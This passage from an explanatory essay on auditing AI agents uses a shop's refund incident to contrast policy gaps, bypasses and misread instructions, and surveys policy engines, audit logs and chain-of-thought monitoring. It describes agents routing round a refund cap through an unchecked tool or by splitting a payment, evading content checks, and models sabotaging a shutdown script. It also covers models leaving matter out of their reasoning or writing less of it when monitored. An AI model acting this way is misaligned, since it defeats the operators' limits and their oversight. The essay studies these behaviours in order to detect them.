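The shop's case is harder for two reasons. First, the cost scheme puts new rules last, and Wu and colleagues say that their approach is unlikely to find flaws that take several new rules to fix. They justify this ordering with research on software bugs, 70–90% of which programmers can fix by changing only elements already in the program. Policies for agents may well have a different mix of faults, since agents take actions that the policy's writers never considered. Second, replaying is less reliable with agents. A recorded packet goes wherever the new rules send it, but an agent whose store credit has been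 refused may look for another way to pay.

Above all, the search does not check whether a complaint is justified. If someone asked why the policy did not refuse a proper refund, the system would still propose rules to block it. Wu and colleagues present their results as suggestions because a tool cannot determine what the operator intended.

### What a policy engine has to log

All these methods depend on knowing which rules the system consulted. In many organizations, a policy engine evaluates each request against written rules and returns a decision. If the log records only that a payment went through, a reader can't tell whether a rule expressly allowed it or no rule covered it.

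XACML 3.0, a language for access rules from the standards body OASIS, defines four decisions: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate. NotApplicable means the engine has no policy that applies to the request. Indeterminate means it could not evaluate the request, for example because information was missing or the network failed. The draft of a successor language, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps all four.

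Under XACML's evaluation table, a rule is NotApplicable either when it doesn't cover the type of request or when it does but its condition is false. A NotApplicable result therefore doesn't by itself show that a rule was missing. Suppose the shop's only rule denies cash refunds that are over 100 and unapproved. A cash refund of 40 and a store credit of 400 would both produce NotApplicable, although the rule covers cash refunds and not store credit. To tell the two cases apart, the log has to show for each rule whether the request was outside its scope or failed its condition.

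A separate component enforces the decision and determines what happens next. XACML describes a deny-biased version, which blocks everything except a Permit, and a permit-biased version, which blocks only a Deny. A permit-biased component would allow the store credit. OASIS strongly recommends a rule that denies whatever no other rule covers, but notes that many web servers treat NotApplicable as permission.

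Some settings remove the evidence even earlier. XACML's permit-unless-deny method of combining rules returns Deny if any rule does and Permit otherwise, so the engine never returns NotApplicable or Indeterminate. The log then contains the same Permit whether a rule allowed the store credit, no rule covered it, or the relevant rule failed to run.

Cedar, an open-source language presented in *Cedar* (2024), denies a request if no permit rule matches or if any forbid rule does, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). Cedar's documentation adds that the response contains the decision and a list of the policies that determined it. If Cedar allowed the store credit, the list would therefore name at least one permit rule. It might be an old rule, written with small amounts in mind, that lets support agents compensate customers. With such an engine, a missing restriction appears in the log as a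 permission that is too broad.

An error can also make an existing rule look absent. Cedar's source code specifies that the engine skips any rule that fails to evaluate. Suppose the shop did have a rule against large unapproved store credits, but it read an approval field that the request lacked. Cedar would skip that rule, and the old permission would allow the credit.

| How 400 in store credit got through | Decision in the engine | Rules listed as reasons | What the investigator should look at next |
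|---|---|---|---|
| No rule applied, and the default was to permit | NotApplicable | none | whether the shop's purposes called for a rule |
| A broad rule on compensation matched | Permit | the broad rule | what its authors meant it to cover |
| A rule allowed store credit of any amount | Permit | the explicit rule | who decided this, and why |
| A rule against it failed to run | Indeterminate in XACML, Allow in Cedar if another rule permits | in Cedar, the other rule | the evaluation errors |

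The explicit permission is not a policy gap, even if it was a bad idea, because someone considered the case and chose to allow it. The broad rule is harder to classify because its wording covered the payment but may have lacked a necessary limit. The list of reasons has the same form in both cases, so telling them apart requires the text of the rule and its history.

For each decision, the log therefore needs to include the engine's own result, any default that replaced it, the request as the engine received it, any errors, and the rules that determined the result, with their versions. XACML engines can return the identifiers and versions of applicable policies, but this feature is optional. The list may also include every policy in force, so it doesn't always show which one determined the result.

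Proving that a rule was missing takes the complete set of rules in force at the time, because even a precise list of the rules an engine used doesn't show which others existed. AWS, which runs a service based on Cedar, distinguishes the policies that determined a decision ("determining policies") from the full set selected for the request ("considered policies"). The shop should keep the considered policies too, and a dated copy of the whole policy set in case the selection left one out.

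An investigator who has the complete set of policies can check it with an automatic solver. *How We Built Cedar* describes a compiler that translates Cedar policies into logical formulas for such a solver, and the translation is sound and complete. The solver could determine whether the policies would have refused any unapproved store credit, of any size. If they would have refused none, that would prove that the gap covered the whole class of payments. This check works only for rules written in a formal language. If a rule exists only in the agent's system prompt, no engine evaluates it, so an investigator has to read the exact text that the agent received and judge what it covers.

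### The hindsight objection

A complete record can prove that no rule forbade large store credits, but it can also prove that no rule forbade store credits on Tuesdays. Any policy leaves out endlessly many rules, and any number of them would have stopped this payment. Calling one of them "missing" means that the policy should have included it. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so after a loss of 400, the lack of a cap on store credit will seem an oversight, even if nobody would have thought of a cap the day before.

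In the airline test described earlier, Anthropic spelled out the purpose of the ban on flight changes only after seeing the model find a way around it. A statement written afterwards is weak evidence of what the policy's authors originally wanted.

Testing a proposed rule on past cases helps catch one error of hindsight, a rule so broad that it would also block payments the shop was happy to make. It can't catch a rule tailored to the incident. A ban on store credit for order 17 would pass any such test because it has no side effects. The same problem arose in Wu and colleagues' experiments on network repairs, where two of nine candidate fixes for the copied rule with the wrong switch number passed. One corrected the number, and the other inserted the missing forwarding entry by hand. Both scored 0.00007 on the measure of disturbance to other traffic, so past data gave no reason to prefer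 the correction to the patch.

It is better to judge the gap by what the organization had written down or done before the event. The shop had already written in its preamble that no large sum should leave without a second person's consent. A rule about Tuesdays or the letter M would not serve that purpose, and a general cap would serve it better than a ban for one order. An investigator needs the version of the preamble in force on the day of the event, with a date that nobody could have changed later.

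OASIS gives an example where this works well. A policy lets everyone in an engineering department change source code except secretaries. The department then merges with another where secretaries are called "administrative assistants", so the rule doesn't cover them. If the company recorded at the time of the merger that it wanted to keep the same policy, a reader can identify the gap and the day it opened without knowing about any later harm.

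Precedents can help when the stated purpose is vague, as it is in the shop, where it is unclear whether a "sum" leaves when the shop issues store credit or only when the customer spends it. Suppose that staff issued 60 store credits above 100 in the previous year and asked a supervisor about 52 of them, although no rule told them to. That would be good evidence that people in the shop understood the purpose to include store credit. *Differential Provenance* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2015) uses a similar method for networks, diagnosing a misrouted packet by comparing it with a similar one that the network handled correctly. The shop could likewise compare order 17 with a store credit that an employee asked a supervisor about.

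But the other eight store credits went out without approval, and if nobody complained, they are precedents too. They may have been mistakes that no one noticed, or they may show that approval was customary but not required. Past practice also offers little guidance on actions no employee has ever taken, and agents are quite likely to find some.

Purposes can conflict as well. If the shop's handbook also tells staff to settle complaints on the spot, an investigator could call the lack of a cap a gap under one purpose and sensible discretion under the other. Reviewers who do not know how the case ended would be less influenced by hindsight, but they still would not know which purpose the shop ranked higher. The shop may also have deliberately left store credit out of the policy, trusting the agent's judgment. Unless someone noted that decision at the time, the record fits both an oversight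 and a choice, and the investigator has no basis for calling the rule missing.

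## How can a record show that a rule was bypassed?

In the second-tool history of order 17, the agent paid 400 through an unchecked tool after the refund tool had cited the cap. The shop already had a rule that covered the payment, so there is no dispute about what rule it should have written. An investigator still has to prove that the agent bypassed the rule, and the single line in the payment log provides very little of that proof.

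### Five facts to establish

The charge has five parts, which need different records.

| What the investigator must show | Record that shows it | Second-tool history |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's text and version in force | a dated copy of the policy | the cap of 100, as it stood that day |
| The rule covered the action | the payment's full details | cash, 400, order 17 |
| The rule reached the agent | the model's exact input before the call | the rejection that cited the cap |
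| The action took place | the payment provider's own record | 400 left the shop's account |
| No valid permission existed | a complete log of approvals | no approval before the payment |

The first part can be difficult because a policy often exists both as prose and as code, and the two can differ. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) translated parts of the τ²-bench customer-service policies into formal rules and built a program that checks every tool call against them before the call runs. Two of their rules are stricter than the written policy. Of the 1,702 calls that the program stopped in their tests, 164 broke only those two rules. These 164 calls did not violate the benchmark's written policy, so an investigator has to specify whether the prose or the code counts as the rule.

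A stored copy of the model's input shows whether the agent received the rule, but not whether it understood it. A refusal message is evidence that the agent received the rule only if the message states the rule. Sankar and colleagues tested one condition in which the refusal message said only that the call had not run, and another in which it named the violated rule and added a hint. An agent that tries a second tool after the first kind of refusal may not know what rule it is bypassing.

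The harness's log is weak evidence for the fourth part because a logged tool call shows only that the agent requested a payment, which the provider may have declined. The fifth part is usually the hardest because it requires showing that there was no approval. Finding no approval in the log proves nothing unless the log would have recorded one.

### What an audit verdict contains

*Auditable Agents*, the paper by Nian and colleagues, starts from the verdict an auditor wants to reach and works backwards to the records. They write the verdict as

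V = (s, c, ν, r, σ).

Here s is the action under audit, c its context, ν the finding (comply or violate), r the responsible component or chain of components, and σ whatever protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on a different property of the record, and Nian and colleagues call these properties dimensions.

| Part | Auditor's question | Dimension | How a record can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
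| s | What happened? | action recoverability | it lists a database call but omits the query |
| c | In what context? | lifecycle coverage | it omits retries and approvals |
| ν | Did the action comply? | policy checkability | it lacks a field that the rule depends on |
| r | Who was responsible? | responsibility attribution | it names the agent that acted but not the one that delegated the task |
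| σ | Can the evidence be trusted? | evidence integrity | anyone can edit the entries |

The verdict has no separate entry for whether the rule reached the agent. It should have one, rather than counting this as context, because a system can violate a policy that its agent never received.

Most of the dimensions have one measure for whether evidence exists and another for whether it is good enough. For actions, coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is the share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. Suppose that reconstructing a payment takes five fields: order, recipient, amount, form of payment and tool. If every payment has a log line like the one for order 17, which omits the form of payment and the tool, the log scores 1 on coverage and 0.6 on fidelity.

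As mentioned earlier, a rule is undecidable if a field it requires is missing from every relevant step. By definition, a decision requires every field in the rule's list, so if one field appears in no relevant step, the list stays incomplete even when all those steps are pooled. Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result, but it has a large practical consequence. If a shop's log format has no field for the form of payment, every rule that distinguishes cash from store credit is undecidable for every payment logged in that format, and later analysis can't recover the form of payment if it left no trace elsewhere.

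The framework covers only rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". It does not cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet used the framework for a complete audit of a deployed system.

### Refused attempts and retries

In the blocked email case mentioned earlier, the policy check stopped the first version, the agent changed the content and tried again, and a person approved the second version. If the log leaves out these steps, an auditor can't tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy, according to Nian and colleagues.

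Even a log that includes the blocked attempt doesn't by itself show whether the agent went on to comply with the rule or evade it. After a check blocks a draft containing a customer's account number, the agent might remove the number, which means the check worked, or spell out the digits as words, which evades the check. The log therefore has to keep both drafts, the rule the first one failed, and whatever the approver saw before approving the second.

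When a log contains no blocked attempt, either no attempt was blocked or nobody recorded the block. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the beginning and end of each phase of a run, but they treat the problem of telling the two cases apart as unsolved. Aegis, a program from the same research group, checks and records tool calls before they run, with a median added delay of 8.3 milliseconds, so delay is a weak reason to leave refusals out of a log.

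Refusals are common, though, and many do not involve misbehavior, so a refusal in the log is weak evidence that an agent disobeyed. Sankar and colleagues sorted the calls that their program stopped. In 572 cases the agent lacked authority, usually because the customer had not confirmed the change or did not own the record. Another 551 were invalid calls, nearly all from telecom agents that tried to use tools on the customer's device, which the agents could not operate. Without the program, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something.

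The agent's next step is more informative. The agent may satisfy the rule, give up, or seek the same effect by another route. When Sankar and colleagues had the program return the violated rule and a hint instead of only a refusal, the agents repeated blocked calls less often and repaired 48 refused actions instead of 34. If an agent receives such an explanation and then pays the same sum through an unchecked tool, the payment is much harder to excuse.

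### A confirmed email without a grant

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, analyzes a constructed case that depends on the missing permission. A firm states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Zhao first narrows this to the checkable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3.

P-7 requires a grant, or permission, for each of these emails. An authorization server, which is separate from the agent, issues and logs the grants. Each grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash (a fingerprint that changes if the file does), and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each keep a log.

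The claim about March can receive one of three verdicts. It is *contradicted* if the records establish that a single email in its scope broke P-7. If the breach consists in something missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* only if there is evidence that the records captured every email in scope and each one conforms. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that is missing. Zhao then varies the evidence:

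- *State A.* The auditor has only the agent's configuration. It lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step. This shows what the agent could do, not what it sent, so the claim is undecidable.
- *State B.* The server logged at 10:02:11 that a user had approved a grant for one recipient and one file. The agent's log has the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway delivered it at 10:02:15 with a matching hash. This email complied, but the claim about March stays open until the auditor has matched every other delivery.
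- *State C.* An email went to a press address after a user confirmed it in the agent's chat interface. The gateway delivered it. The server's log is complete and contains no grant for it, so the claim is contradicted.
- *State D.* The agent's log names no grant for another email and lacks the identifier that would link it to entries elsewhere. The server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. The verdict on this email is undecidable.

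(A fifth state, in which a signed log omits an email that the gateway delivered, concerns the trustworthiness of the record itself.)

In state C, the confirmation comes from the agent's own interface, so the evidence comes from the system under audit. It shows a click under somebody's account at a certain time. The grant comes from a server that the agent doesn't control and is tied to a specific recipient and file, so swapping the attachment after the approval would produce a mismatch. Zhao cites a draft internet standard under which confirmations of this kind "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

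*Trident* (2026), a security architecture for agents, restricts permissions further. Each approval covers one use of the exact call that the user saw, and the system asks again if the agent later proposes the same call. P-7 is looser, since one grant may list several documents for one recipient. Zhao defends this by arguing that people who must approve every action may start approving without looking. The misread approval, "Refund order 17", included no amount. Either design would have caught the error, because a grant for 40 would not have matched a refund of 400.

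State C proves a violation of P-7, but not a bypass in the sense used here. The records don't show that P-7 ever reached the agent, and an agent that had just received a user's confirmation could reasonably have believed it had approval. The gateway also delivered the email without checking for a grant, which is an enforcement gap, and Zhao recommends adding that check. To attribute the violation to the agent's choice, an investigator would need a record showing that the model's input included P-7, or a refusal citing it, before the email went out.

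### Why a lost log is not a violation

Neither state C nor state D has a surviving record of a grant. The verdicts differ because the log in state C would have shown any grant, whereas in state D someone may have approved the email during the hour whose log was lost. Zhao therefore calls it an error to report a violation in state D, and treats the lost log as a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping.

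This could reward carelessness or even deliberate deletion, because a firm whose logs disappear gets "undecidable" where a firm with good logs gets "contradicted". The separate finding prevents this only if it has consequences of its own, such as a contract penalty for missing logs as heavy as the penalty for the violations they might conceal. Penalizing the firm would still be fairer than accusing the agent, which had no control over a storage migration.

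A check that runs before an action can treat missing data differently from an audit done afterward. The program that Sankar and colleagues built refuses a call whenever the data needed to judge it are missing or malformed. The refusal delays the action, but someone can supply the data and try again. An auditor who treated missing data the same way would report a violation for every gap in a log.

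### The part of the rule still open

An audit can continue after a verdict of "undecidable". Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, developed an algorithm that checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the part it could not check. They treat each basic statement as true, false or unknown, according to the log. For a rule about a single payment, the algorithm fills in the known values, leaves the unknown statements as they are, and simplifies the result. For a rule about all payments or all messages, it checks the cases in the log and keeps a clause to cover any that appear later.

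The shop's cap says that a payment is not cash, or is not over 100, or has an approval:

¬cash ∨ ¬over100 ∨ approved.

For order 17, the remainder shrinks as the investigator finds more records.

| What the log contains | What remains of the rule |
|---|---|
| the amount, 400 | ¬cash ∨ approved |
| also the form of payment, cash | approved |
| also a complete approval log with no entry for order 17 | false: the payment broke the cap |

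An investigator who has only the amount already knows to look for evidence that the payment was not cash or that someone approved it. If the approval log had a gap, the third row would be missing, and the remaining question would be whether someone approved the payment.

Garg and colleagues proved that the remainder is equivalent to the original policy however the log is later extended, and that it contains only statements the log doesn't show to be true or false. The first guarantee assumes that new information only fills in unknowns. If an entry the log recorded as true turns out to be forged, the auditor has to go back to the original policy.

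The method also shows that the fields a rule requires depend on the case. Suppose the cap's listed fields are the form of payment, the amount and the approval, and the log has no approval field. A refund of 40 complies whether or not anyone approved it, and the algorithm returns "true" as soon as it has the amount. The result about missing fields, read literally, would make this and every other payment undecidable under the cap. An auditor should therefore work out the remainder before deciding that a verdict is impossible.

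Garg and colleagues distinguish four reasons why a statement can be unknown. It may require human judgment, concern the future, be recorded in another system's log, or depend on past events that nobody recorded. They estimated that a machine could settle every basic statement in 17 of the 84 clauses on disclosing patient information in HIPAA, the American health-privacy rule, and at least 80% of the statements in another 24. A person must settle others, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious when it sent the patient's data to the police. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) reports an implementation that checked simulated logs against the same rule fast enough for practical use. Agents' instructions are probably even harder to check, since a phrase like "be generous with loyal customers" leaves almost everything to judgment.

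### A proof for every access

An auditor's job is easier if every request for an action must include its justification, as *Evidence-based Audit* (Vaughan, Jia and colleagues, 2008) proposes. A small trusted program, the kernel, stands between an application and a resource such as a file system. To open a file, the application must give the kernel a formal proof that the rules permit it. The kernel logs the proof, performs the operation, and then logs a signed receipt that links the request to its result. The log thus shows both that the action took place and what permitted it.

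Such a proof is much like one term of the polynomials described earlier, because it lists the rules and statements used in a particular derivation. It can also contain unnecessary material. In one example, a logged proof contains signed requests from two parties, B and C. Simplifying the proof removes C's signature, which wasn't needed, so B is accountable for the request. Vaughan and colleagues proved that simplification always ends and gives the same result in any order, so two auditors simplifying the same proof can't reach different answers. Vaughan and colleagues would also keep the original proof, since an unneeded signature may mean that the application is malfunctioning.

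If the shop's second tool had been behind a kernel of this kind, the agent would have needed a proof that the rules permitted 400 in cash on order 17, and it could not have built one without an approval. The kernel makes it nearly impossible to bypass a formal rule with any action that passes through it, but the rule itself can still be wrong. Vaughan and colleagues describe a bad rule that lets anyone who may read and append to a file also overwrite it. Each use of that rule leaves a proof containing the rule's name, so an administrator can find the mistake and correct it.

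They also give a less obvious case, a rule under which permission to overwrite a file includes permission to append to it. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the file's users expect. They suggest that examining the logged proofs would help an administrator decide, especially if the log includes proofs that the system rejected. Refused attempts therefore help in judging the rules as well as the agent.

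Vaughan and colleagues contrast their system with an older design by Cederquist and colleagues that has no gatekeeper. In the older design, participants choose which proofs to log, and they are "guilty until proved innocent" of any action that someone else observed. This is the opposite of how a missing record is treated in Zhao's case. Presuming guilt is defensible when participants know in advance that they must file proofs and control whether they do. In state D, however, the server lost the record, so the presumption would punish the wrong party.

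### Four refunds of 100

Suppose the agent instead sends the 400 on order 17 as four cash refunds of 100. The refund tool checks each one, finds it within the cap and permits it under r1. All the records are complete and no check fails.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each passes the check on single purchases, but together they exceed the daily limit by $20. The paper argues that making this check more accurate would not help, because no single purchase contains the total. The company in this example has a written daily limit, so its agent plainly broke a rule that no software enforced. The shop, however, has no rule about totals, only the purpose stated in its preamble.

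The argument for calling this a bypass depends on the cap's purpose. If each press of the button counted as a separate refund, pressing it four times would be enough to avoid the cap. The cap would then restrict nothing, so the shop can't have meant "refund" that way. Splitting one payment into four also has no obvious purpose except to avoid asking a supervisor. A shop would hardly accept "each one was under 100" as an excuse from a human employee who did the same.

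It can be called a policy gap because the cap limits a single refund, and each refund stayed within the limit. If breaching the preamble were enough for a bypass, the 400 in store credit would have been a bypass too. So would every other policy gap, since all of them go against the organization's stated purposes, and there would be no distinction between a gap and a bypass. United States legislators faced the same problem and made it a separate offence to split cash transactions to evade the reports that banks must file.

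The second argument is stronger about the rule itself. Unless the policy defines a refund as everything paid on one order, the shop was missing a rule on totals. The agent may still have been knowingly evading the cap, and a record of earlier refusals can help a lot in determining whether it was.

| What the log shows before the four refunds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The tool refused 400 and said that larger refunds need a supervisor | the agent knew that this money required consent and avoided asking |
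| The tool refused 400 and said "maximum 100 per transaction" | the message itself may have prompted the split |
| A supervisor refused the 400 | the agent overrode a decision about this very payment |
| No refused attempt in a complete log, and complaints about four separate items | four ordinary refunds |
| No refused attempt, in a log that does not record refusals | undecidable |

The third row shows a bypass however the cap is interpreted, because the supervisor's refusal was an instruction that covered the payment and reached the agent. The first row is strong evidence of evasion, but the rule's text may still have a gap. If it does, an investigator should report both the gap and the evasion, because the shop needs a new rule and also has an agent that looks for ways around the existing ones.

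The second row is a realistic risk. Sankar and colleagues also built a search for a permitted call close to the refused one. In their example, an account has spent 60 of a budget of 100, the agent asks for 70, and the search proposes 40. That is safe because the budget includes what the account has already spent. The shop's cap ignores earlier refunds. Under it, the nearest permitted refund to 400 is 100, and an agent given this suggestion could refund the full sum by following it four times. Sankar and colleagues tested the search only on recorded refusals and did not show its proposals to the agents. A shop that did show them would have to log them along with the refusals.

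A limit on the total or the number of payments removes the ambiguity. In an example from *Trident*, a task allows one payment, and the agent proposes a second, small one to the vendor's usual account. The amount is under the cap, but the system still has to ask the user because a second payment exceeds the task's limit. If the shop had limited its agent to one unapproved refund per order, the agent would have broken the rule with the second refund of 100, and nobody would need to establish its intent. The shop can't apply such a limit to order 17 retroactively, because the rule was not in force when the agent paid.

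## Can a record show that the agent misunderstood an instruction?

In the approval history of order 17, the supervisor wrote "refund order 17" and meant one item worth 40, but the agent refunded all 400. To show that the agent misunderstood, an investigator has to distinguish four things that people often group together as "the instruction".

| What the investigator wants to know | On order 17 | How to find out |
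|---|---|---|
| The words the person gave | "refund order 17" | the messaging system can store them |
| The text that reached the model | the message, the ticket and the policy, as the harness assembled them | the harness can store the exact input |
| The reading the agent adopted | every item, 400 | infer it from actions, stated reasoning and reruns |
| What the person meant | one item, 40 | infer it from the ticket, past practice and the supervisor's account |

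A misunderstanding is a mismatch between what the person meant and how the agent interpreted it, and no system can store either. Comparing the supervisor's stored words with the agent's stored input still helps to locate the fault. If the harness altered the message on the way, the harness is at fault. If the message arrived intact and could mean either 40 or 400, the supervisor's wording contributed. If it arrived intact and could only mean 40, the agent either misread a clear instruction or disregarded it.

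The agent may never have compared different readings of the instruction. A model can go straight from "refund order 17" to a refund call containing the order total. Any reading we attribute to it is then only the interpretation that best fits what it did.

### Instructions lost on the way

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation gets too long, the harness drops old messages or replaces them with a summary.

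Suppose the supervisor had written "refund order 17, but only the kettle". Sixty messages later, the harness condenses the conversation, and the summary says "supervisor approved a refund for order 17". The agent then refunds 400. The model's input at the time of the payment did not contain the restriction, so the agent neither misread nor disobeyed it. To an auditor who has only the original message, however, the payment looks like disobedience.

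In the same way, a rule that was in the agent's input at the start of the session may be gone by the time of the call.

The record needs to include the exact input behind each consequential call, any summary in that input, and a list of the messages the summary replaced. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) applies a similar principle to documents that an agent looks up. Its record lists the passages that entered the context window, not everything the agent could have searched. It identifies passages by number, which works only if someone also keeps the text of each passage as it was at the time.

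Storage is a weak reason not to keep the full input. Vispute and Kadam give a rough estimate of 560 kilobytes for saving the accumulated state at every step of a ten-step task. Long sessions take far more, but a harness can save space by storing each message once and listing the messages that went into each call.

Even a complete record of the agent's input doesn't show whether the missing words mattered. To find out, an investigator can put "only the kettle" back and run the agent again. If it now refunds the kettle alone, the shortened context explains the overpayment. If it still refunds 400, something else was wrong too.

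### Asking the agent to record its reasons

Vispute and Kadam propose that the agent write down its reasons as it works, in a format they call the Agent Execution Record. At every step the agent fills in three fields:

- *intent*, which is why it chose the action
- *observation*, which is what it concluded from the result
- *inference*, which is how that conclusion affects its strategy.

A separate file keeps each version of the agent's plan and names the step that led to a revision.

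In the paper's running example, an agent investigates why users can't connect to a database. It first checks the name lookup, finds that it works, and records that it has ruled out this cause. Next it finds that one of three machines is not accepting connections. It records that this explains the symptom but not the root cause, and changes its plan to focus on that machine. Two steps later it concludes that the machine ran out of memory. Its final verdict cites steps 2, 3 and 4 as evidence, but not step 1. The cited steps resemble a witness in the database sense, except that the agent picked them itself and nobody proved that they suffice to support the verdict.

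Vispute and Kadam argue for recording an agent's reasons as it acts because identical actions can have different motives. An agent might check the connection service in one run because it is next on a list, and in another because the error message contained a telltale code. The tool calls would be the same. They claim only that extracting the motive from free text later is unreliable and hard to standardize, not that recovering it is impossible. That is a fair argument for a fixed format, but an agent could still write the same sentence in the intent field in both runs, so the format doesn't guarantee that the record will distinguish the two motives.

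They concede that the fields contain what the agent reports about its reasoning, and that the agent may rationalize or write something plausible but empty. Even so, an intent field could help with order 17, where several faults produce the same payment.

| Intent recorded before the agent paid 400 | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "Refund all items, as the supervisor approved" | a misread approval |
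| "Refund the 40 item" | a slip in filling in the amount |
| "Approval covers the 40 item, but refund everything to settle the complaint" | a knowing excess |
| "Process the refund" | nothing useful |

Vispute and Kadam also describe software that logs the tool calls independently and compares them with the agent's account. In one case from their deployment, an agent reported searching in Montreal, but the actual call named Ashburn. The comparison would catch the slip in the second row of the table but not the misread approval, because there the stated intent and the payment match and both are wrong.

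The paper, published in March 2026, describes an evaluation that had not been run. Experts would rate the stated intent of 50 randomly chosen steps, and software would check whether agents that report ruling out a cause actually ran the relevant test. An early deployment informed the design, but the paper contains no results on how often the intent field is right.

### How far to trust the chain of thought

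Many models also write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading this text can be far more effective for catching misbehavior than looking at actions and outputs alone. For order 17, a sentence such as "the supervisor has approved the full 400", written before the payment, would be the most direct evidence of a misreading that a log could hold.

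A chain of thought is better evidence for some questions than for others. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes asking why a model did something from asking what steps it took. The chain of thought might well show that the agent added up all the items on the order. It is harder to tell whether the agent did so because of the supervisor's message or because the customer was angry, since the text can include one influence and omit another.

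Researchers test for such omissions by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning reveals it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses four tests of this kind, which add a hint to a science question, reward deliberately wrong answers, supply stored information about the user that could sway the advice, or suggest a wrong moral judgment. A separate monitor reads the reasoning, without the final answer, and tries to identify the influence. The researchers can score the monitor's answer because they know what they planted. An investigator of a real incident has no known influence to check against, and so can't tell from the text alone whether the reasoning is complete.

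A model could also leave things out of its reasoning on purpose. Researchers measure this ability by asking models to solve problems under a restriction on their reasoning, such as thinking about genetics without using the word "chromosome". According to *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% when the restriction applied to its final output. The low rate for reasoning is reassuring about deliberate concealment, but a model that can't censor its reasoning may still fail to mention what drove its answer.

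Later models are less reassuring. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warned that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

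The trend appears to come from how developers build models. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of task a model can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked this ability to underlying models that predict text better and to some architecture changes. It also found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* had found that control decreased with more such training. Different training setups may explain the two results, but the earlier one is no longer a safe reason for optimism.

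The new figures have less bearing on misread instructions, though. Interpreting "refund order 17" takes far less reasoning than 40 minutes of mathematics, and models could probably always do it without writing anything down. A chain of thought that doesn't discuss what the supervisor meant is therefore only weak evidence about whether the agent misunderstood. The loss of written reasoning matters more for elaborate evasions, which an investigator needs to rule out before accepting that a payment was an honest mistake.

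Some statements in the chain of thought are also stronger evidence than others. "The supervisor approved 400" fits an honest misreading, but an agent with something to hide might write it too. "This is more than the supervisor approved" is stronger evidence because it counts against the agent, and an agent hiding something would have left it out. Knowing about monitoring can affect both kinds of statement. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found agents wrote markedly less reasoning after being told that a monitor was reading it, so announcing audits in the system prompt may leave auditors with less reasoning to examine.

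The shop may not have the text of the agent's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed vendors' documentation in May 2026, found that OpenAI gave customers only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic offered the full text, a summary or nothing, and for some models the default was nothing. A summary can easily omit the phrase that shows which reading of the instruction the agent adopted.

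Asking the agent afterwards what it meant is unreliable, because its account can be wrong even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put a word into a model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. By altering the model's internal activity, they could change whether it treated the planted word as intentional.

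### Rerunning the case with a clearer instruction

The clearer-instruction test described earlier is a counterfactual rerun, in which the investigator restores the original input, changes one thing and runs the agent many times. Its result doesn't depend on what the agent writes about itself.

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, show why such methods are needed with the example of a coding agent that adds a bug to the code that monitors it. The agent may be scheming or merely confused. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* uses the same example and adds a third possibility, that the model thought someone had instructed it to add the bug.

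In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, ran the best-known test of this kind. It gave models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working, even when they had been told to allow the shutdown. The models looked like they were bypassing a rule and, to some readers, like they were trying to survive.

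Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected ambiguous instructions. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions of a similar environment. They counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately after the warning, which let the shutdown happen.

| Version | Runs that complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
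| Instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing it takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each with the precedence instruction. In the runs where Gemini did not comply with the plain instruction to allow shutdown, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those runs, its reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

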